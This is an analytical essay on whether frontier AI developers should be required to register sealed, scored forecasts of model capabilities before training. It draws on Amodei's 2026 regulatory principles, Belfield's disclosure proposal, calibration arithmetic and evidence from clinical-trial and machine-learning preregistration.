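In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that transparency was no longer enough. According to The Decoder, the company proposed mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency with the power to block models. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

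Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the following duties and powers:

- Developers would assess risk when they start training a new frontier model, when they begin to use it internally and when they release it.
- Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
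- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that lacked the protections its abilities called for.

The first of these would move a compulsory risk assessment to the start of training. Neither Mynavi News nor Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, which summarizes the same list, mentions a prediction of specific abilities. As with the Seoul commitments, the assessor would need some idea of what the model will be able to do. Legislators would have to decide whether companies must state that expectation in a checkable form.

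In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the requirement but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a separate compliance framework for California alongside its own policy. A dated numerical forecast would be harder to game than a general discussion of risk, because the finished model provides an independent check, though a company could still protect itself by forecasting a very wide range.

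Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It will start pretraining its next model in January 2027 only if it judges its security and safety improvements sufficient, and it is trying out a 14-day wait after training before it uses a new frontier model to improve its successor. Both measures depend on its safeguards and on models that already exist. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders repeated their call for common capability limits based mainly on loss a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared.

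### A proposal to state expected capability in advance

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, considers what the Seoul commitments should mean in practice. Belfield proposes that before a frontier run, developers disclose what capability level they expect and whether they expect the model to approach any risk threshold, using the terms of their own policies, such as Anthropic's safety levels. They would also share the run's expected dates, its compute, a description of the training data, the security measures and the names of the groups that will test the model.

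He argues that governments would no longer learn about a powerful model from a company blog post. Testers could keep staff free for the end of training, and agencies could prepare their cyberdefenses. After the run, anyone could compare the company's earlier statements with its actions.

Belfield also expects that outsiders will be able to check the disclosures against one another. If the dates, compute, data and expected capability are consistent, outsiders can have more confidence in all four, and a mismatch would prompt questions. Suppose a company announces a run of 10^26 operations lasting 100 days, on processors that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run would need about 29,000 processors. If the company also reports a cluster of 100,000 such processors devoted to the run, the run would finish in about 29 days, so at least one figure must be wrong or incomplete.

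This check works well for the physical quantities but much less well for capability. BLOOM, for example, took more compute to train than Qwen-14B but scored far lower on MMLU. Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between a run's compute and the model's capability. A regulator who saw a low capability estimate next to a large compute figure could ask for an explanation but couldn't calculate the correct estimate. Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible, and he wants companies to disclose how they will watch for surprises during training.

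He considers three objections. The first is the burden on companies, which he thinks would be small because they already plan their runs in detail and should already have such predictions to meet their other Seoul commitments. He may be too optimistic about the predictions, given how little OpenAI could say in 2026 about which abilities would come next.

The second objection is that details of security or location could help attackers, so he would give those only to governments. The third is that competitors could learn about a company's costs, release dates and likely performance. He would weigh this commercial harm against the public benefit case by case. He also notes that disclosure to the public or to a government shouldn't raise the antitrust problems that private deals between rivals might.

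A government that received the forecast would also hold a copy the developer couldn't alter, which is the main thing OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions lacked. But Belfield proposes no scoring rule, and safety levels are coarse. Two models at the same level can differ greatly in what they can do, so a company could predict every level correctly while learning very little about its models. His proposal would work better if companies added probabilities and a few named tests to their forecasts.

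The table compares what each text would have developers predict. A "miss" means that the prediction turned out to be wrong.

| Text | Who predicts | What | When | Who sees it | What follows from a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Anthropic's staff | Chance that test results will improve before the next full tests | When assessing an existing model | Mainly Anthropic | Nothing specified |
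| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Anthropic | Completion dates for its own safeguards, not capability | In its Roadmap | The public | Anthropic revises the goal |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 draft | OpenAI | Whether a model will reach high or critical risk | Before it does, with no fixed date | OpenAI | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Nobody has to; OpenAI tests during development and before release | – | – | – | – |
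| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, 2026 | Nobody has to; the case covers alignment, containment and monitoring | – | Before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues | Senior reviewers and internal overseers | – |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that signed | Risk, "as appropriate" | Before and during training | The public in part, governments in more detail | Nothing |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Developers of very large models | Planned training runs | Every quarter, under the proposed rule | US government | Nothing specified |
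| EU AI Act | Developers | Whether compute will pass 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | Possible fine for failing to notify |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that signed | When they will pass their highest risk tier so far | In their safety framework | AI Office; the public may see only a summary | A new estimate at the next review |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Only their own planned compute | When deciding whether the law applies | Nobody in particular | The law may apply unexpectedly |
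| Amodei's principles, 2026 | Developers | Risk of the new model | When training starts | Not specified | Nothing specified; authorities could block a model they found too risky |
| Belfield's proposal, 2025 | Developers | Expected capability level and any risk threshold the model will approach | Before training | The public or trusted governments | Questions from outsiders, but no penalty |

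## Whether a forecasting requirement would change how models are built

No company policy or law yet requires a developer to give a numerical forecast of what a planned model will be able to do. One argument for such a rule is that developers usually train a model first and test it for hazards afterward. If a company had to state before the run what score it expected on hacking tests, someone would have to consider the possibility of a very high score while the company could still shrink the run, delay it or move it to a more secure cluster.

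A forecast would also give the company time to prepare. Better security, a harder test or a new monitor can take months to build, and a company that waits for test results before starting will already have the model on its servers while it builds them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes involving governments in stages. Companies would first notify governments of planned frontier runs. Later, regulators might require a safety case for each run, including evidence of the capabilities the developer expects. Eventually, companies might need advance approval for certain runs, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield thinks schools and job-retraining services could use the warning too.

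A written forecast also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that an alarming result was roughly what it expected. Other people can point out that the forecast missed the result, and a rule can require the company to stop when that happens.

Forecasters can learn from even a small miss. For *BMMS* (2026), a study of whether language models comply with written policies, researchers predicted what share of the material from each law would pass their filters. For Colorado's AI Act, they predicted 10% to 25% and got 22.6%. For Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the result was about two thirds of the lowest value they had predicted. They traced the miss to the article's wording, which puts a duty on the company that designs a system. They reported it because they think a failed prediction is more useful to readers than one the researchers leave out. They declined to call their predictions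 a registration because no third party could verify that the record was unaltered.

If a rule required companies to forecast only loss, they could still build models first and find out afterward what they can do. Forecasting GPT-4's loss was part of this approach at OpenAI, because it let engineers do their trial and error on small models. Loss forecasts also help companies invest more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that scaling laws have let companies make massive investments with relative confidence about what they will get. A company can have this confidence and still know nothing about the model's hacking skills.

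Requiring forecasts of hazardous abilities might lead developers to scale up in smaller steps. In the invented HumanEval example from the GPT-4 section, uncertainty about k left the forecast for the typical pass rate between 49% and 61%. Suppose the developer first trains a model with a tenth of the planned compute and measures a pass rate of 45%. This would use 10% more compute and narrow the forecast for the full run to between 57% and 60%. If 60% on some test marked a dangerous level, neither forecast would rule it out. But if the level were 65% and the developer had to allow a few points for error, the narrower forecast could make the full run acceptable. The developer would still be learning by building, but with a smaller model and less at stake.

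### A workable rule

An existing preregistration form for ordinary machine learning could be adapted. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits registration into two parts. Researchers complete part A before training, stating the question, data, measure of success and baseline. They complete part B before the final test, describing the finished model, saying whether they have already looked at the test data and listing any departures from part A.

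A frontier developer could file part A before pretraining and part B before the main stage of post-training. The list of departures would be important because developers change their methods during long runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and the list would keep honest changes of plan visible.

The measure of success needs to be in part A because the choice of measure can determine how good the result looks. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study of how widely people share posts on social media. A model that only had to predict whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, since few posts do. When the model had to predict the number of re-posts from the same data, it explained only about 35% of the variation.

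For a frontier model, the registration might contain:

- the planned compute for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and the expected loss on a named test text
- an 80% interval for each of about ten benchmarks, some of them picked by the outside body, with the version and scoring method
- for each hazardous ability, a score that the developer thinks the model has only a 2% chance of exceeding
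- the elicitation, including tools, number of attempts and tokens per attempt, with an allowance for techniques that people may invent later
- everything the forecasters had already seen, including results from the run itself

An outside body would keep a sealed copy, run the tests and open the forecast afterward. The auditors described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would suit the job, since they would have secure access to non-public information to verify companies' safety claims. A government agency could do it too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a related proposal that high-risk organizations register their research plans with an authority, which would check them against agreed restrictions. The precedents are ethics boards for research on people and the US Food and Drug Administration's review of clinical trials. Both are slow, but the proposal would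 automate much of the screening.

The consequence should depend on the kind of miss. If a model exceeds one of the 2% scores, the developer would stop training and using it until the developer has matched the safeguards to the new result and filed a new forecast. Misses on ordinary benchmarks would lead to a review of the forecasting method and perhaps a smaller step next time. If a score falls below the interval, the testers should check their elicitation. No one should fine a developer for an honest miss, because forecasters who fear a fine will make their intervals as wide as they can. Fines make more sense for failing to register or for hiding what the forecasters had seen.

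### What a count of misses can show

Suppose a developer registers ten independent 80% intervals and its forecasters are well calibrated. Each interval has a 20% chance of missing the result, so the expected number of misses is two. The chance of exactly m misses is

P(m) = [10! / (m!(10 − m)!)] × 0.2^m × 0.8^(10 − m)

If a developer makes ten independent forecasts with well-calibrated 80% intervals, the chance that five or more miss is about 3%. A rule that ordered a review at five misses would therefore rarely flag a developer with well-calibrated intervals, but it would catch an overconfident one fairly often. If the developer's 80% intervals contained the result only half the time, five or more would miss in 62% of cases.

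Forecasts for one model share assumptions, so they tend to be wrong at the same time. In Pachocki's view, a huge range of abilities follows from one number, the pretraining loss.

Suppose a shared assumption has a 10% chance of failing. Each interval has an 80% chance of missing if the assumption fails and about a 13% chance if it holds. The overall chance of a miss is still 20% per interval, so the forecaster is as well calibrated as before.

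| Forecaster | Chance of five or more misses out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Well calibrated, independent misses | 3% |
| Well calibrated, 10% chance that a shared assumption fails | 10% |
| Well calibrated, all ten intervals hit or miss together | 20% |
| Overconfident (intervals hold the result half the time), independent misses | 62% |

The ten forecasts in the second row give about as much information about calibration as three independent ones would, so five misses on one model are a good reason for a review but not for a penalty. The outside body could learn more by pooling records across several models or several developers, although an industry-wide change of method could still make all the forecasts wrong at once.

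The 2% scores avoid this problem. With three hazardous abilities, the chance that a well-calibrated developer exceeds at least one of its scores is at most 3 × 2%, or 6%, however closely the three are connected. At worst, such a developer would have to stop needlessly on about one model in seventeen. Nobody can check from a handful of models whether a claimed 2% is accurate, so this part of the rule depends on the forecasters' honesty and on outside reviewers asking how they arrived at the number.

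### Objections

#### Developers would make their forecasts vague or deliberately high

Statisticians discourage needlessly wide intervals by scoring the width of an interval as well as whether it contains the result. For an 80% interval, the score is

width + 10 × (distance by which the result falls outside)

and lower is better. If a developer forecasts 40% to 60% and the result is 55%, it scores 20. If the result is 65%, it scores 20 + 50 = 70. The interval from 0% to 100% always scores 100. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the range they really believe, with a 10% chance on each side. The outside body could publish the scores and compare them with those from a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will match the previous one. Belfield likewise expects outsiders to compare companies that disclose precise information with those that are vague.

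A forecast that is too high is harder to deal with, because a developer that predicts very strong hacking skills can't be surprised by them. The best response is to attach duties to the forecast, as OpenAI's 2023 draft framework did. If the top of the forecast range reaches a dangerous level, the developer must have the matching safeguards ready before the run starts. A developer that forecasts too high then spends extra money and time, and one that forecasts too low risks having to stop. A company that already planned to use the strictest safeguards could still forecast high without extra expense or delay. Its forecasting record would be uninformative, but the public would have the protection the rule was meant to provide.

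#### Nobody can list abilities that nobody has imagined

This is true even of the developers, as OpenAI's uncertainty about its next models shows. But the list would still catch known abilities that arrive early, such as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and the elicitation allowance would cover some of the gains from new techniques.

For the rest, the registered loss could serve as a general alarm. Mint quotes Pachocki's view that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression". If he is right, a loss well below the forecast would be a reason to explore the model broadly before anyone relies on it. It would not detect surprises from post-training, which, judging by the o-series models, can be just as large.

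Developers could also state the probability that, within six months of a model's release, someone will find an ability that was not on their list and is serious enough to change the safeguards. If they put this at 5% for each of twenty models and it happened with six of them, it would be clear that the lists were much too short. Learning this would take years, and a referee would have to decide which discoveries count.

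#### Disclosure helps rivals

A forecast reveals how much compute a company plans to use and how strong it expects its next model to be. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Mowshowitz agrees that publishing them hurt OpenAI competitively. Publishing a forecast would hurt a company more, because rivals would still have time to respond to the model.

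Filing a sealed copy would remove most of this disadvantage, because competitors would see the forecast only after the release, when they can test the model themselves. The holder could still leak it, which is a reason to choose a body with experience of keeping commercial secrets. The seal would also keep the forecast from schools, security teams and everyone else who could prepare for the model, unless the developer or the government published a less detailed version early.

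#### With repeated reinforcement learning, it is unclear when a run begins

Developers now improve one pretrained model repeatedly, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, whose losses were almost the same. Caputo points out a similar difficulty with the EU's compute threshold. Regulators would have to stretch the law's phrase "cumulative compute used" quite far to capture what reasoning models gain after pretraining.

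Pretraining, at least, still has a recognizable start. According to OpenAI's Pachocki, developers can still separate creating a model from the later work of drawing out particular abilities. For that later work, the rule could be based on compute instead of runs. A developer might have to file a new forecast before each 50% increase in the total reinforcement learning compute used on a model, so doubling the compute would take two forecasts. These would be easier than the forecast made before pretraining, since the forecasters could measure the existing model and extrapolate from its results.

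If a developer makes frequent forecasts, each starting from the latest model, it could predict every small step correctly and still pass a dangerous level. The rule would therefore also need fixed danger levels, which the companies' own policies already contain.

#### A forecast without consequences changes nothing

Consequences for missed forecasts are difficult to introduce in a competitive industry, because a company that binds itself to stop after a miss may lose ground to one that doesn't. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for outside supervision of AI companies, suggests writing automatic stops into a contract that takes effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed, as some treaties wait for enough ratifications. Registration could begin earlier, because sealing a document requires very little of a company. If a stop later became binding, the outside body would already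 have some idea of how often well-run companies miss.

This order is reasonable, but it is unclear whether the early stage would have any effect when forecasts are recorded but cannot stop a training run. Medicine has the longest experience with requirements of this kind.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Registration in medicine requires investigators to name their primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment, before they have results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after this became standard. (This is Robert Kaplan, a health researcher, not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.) It covered 55 large randomized trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Each cost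 more than $500,000 a year. Nearly every trial of that size gets published, so researchers could not have left the failures unpublished.

Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were registered in advance with ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, and none of the earlier ones were.

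Other results from the later trials suggest why fewer of them reported success. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If investigators had been free to choose their headline result afterward, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Investigators had more of that freedom before 2000, when 23% of the papers did not specify a primary outcome.

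Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. About 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo for comparison, so the later drugs were not tested against stronger competitors. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the later trials, which should have made success more likely. But Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. The sample is small, and the NHLBI became directly involved in running most of the later trials. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which makes any added benefit harder to detect. Every early trial was unregistered and every late one was registered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

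The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials in many areas of medicine and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33, or 28%. Even so, most of the largest trials did not show a benefit, which fits the suspicion that 57% was too high.

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and the method and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared all 71 Registered Reports in psychology that its researchers had found by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers from the same period that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

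The gap is too large to be due to chance. Less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible explanation, according to the study, but researchers chose whether to use Registered Reports. They may have done so more often for doubtful hypotheses or for repeating disputed experiments, which would lower the success rate even if the format itself had no effect. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony still found relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended, and set out to build a database that pairs each Registered Report with a closely matched ordinary paper.

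These results suggest that AI developers' published forecasting records would look worse under a requirement. OpenAI and Meta each chose one benchmark forecast to show as an example, and both forecasts were successful. If developers had to register ten forecasts and report all of them, readers would also see the failures.

There is much less evidence about whether a forecasting requirement would change how developers build models. A trial's investigators register what they will measure, not what they expect to find, and registration does not change the drug. Medical practice changed because others acted on honest results. The Women's Health Initiative, one of the registered trials, found that a combination of hormones increased heart disease in women. An economic analysis that Kaplan and Irvin cite estimated that the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it. For frontier models,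 a regulator, an insurer or the customers would have to fill the role of doctors who stop prescribing a drug.

### Trials of pre-registration in machine learning

Hofman and colleagues tried registration in machine learning by giving their form to six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. All but one saw clear value in the form. Filling in part A made several students decide in advance on questions such as how to replace missing answers, which they would otherwise have settled after seeing how well each option worked. One student later preferred a different method but kept to the registered one.

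The interviews afterward were less encouraging. When the researchers asked what the students would do if the final test score were lower than they expected, half described steps that involved going back to the test data. Two thought they should be able to keep revising the registration. Six students in one exercise can't represent a profession, but these were volunteers who had just heard the purpose of the form explained. Staff at a company with a release date would have stronger reasons to revise, so the second copy held by outsiders matters more than the form.

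In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues describe a more ambitious attempt. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, they and others ran workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Researchers submitted plans without results, reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design, and the researchers ran the experiments only after their plan was accepted. The organizers wanted to weaken the pressure to beat the best existing benchmark score. They argue that this pressure keeps failed experiments from being published, so other groups waste effort repeating them.

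The 2020 workshop produced 23 finished papers, which appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. The 2021 workshop's page, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, with results due the following spring. The dblp computer science bibliography lists only three finished papers under *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021). The other seven teams may have got poor results, published elsewhere or moved on to other work, but readers can't tell how their predictions turned out.

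A frontier developer could likewise register a forecast, dislike the result and shelve the model, and the miss would never become public. The duty to report would therefore have to begin when the developer registers the forecast and cover models that it abandons or keeps for internal use.
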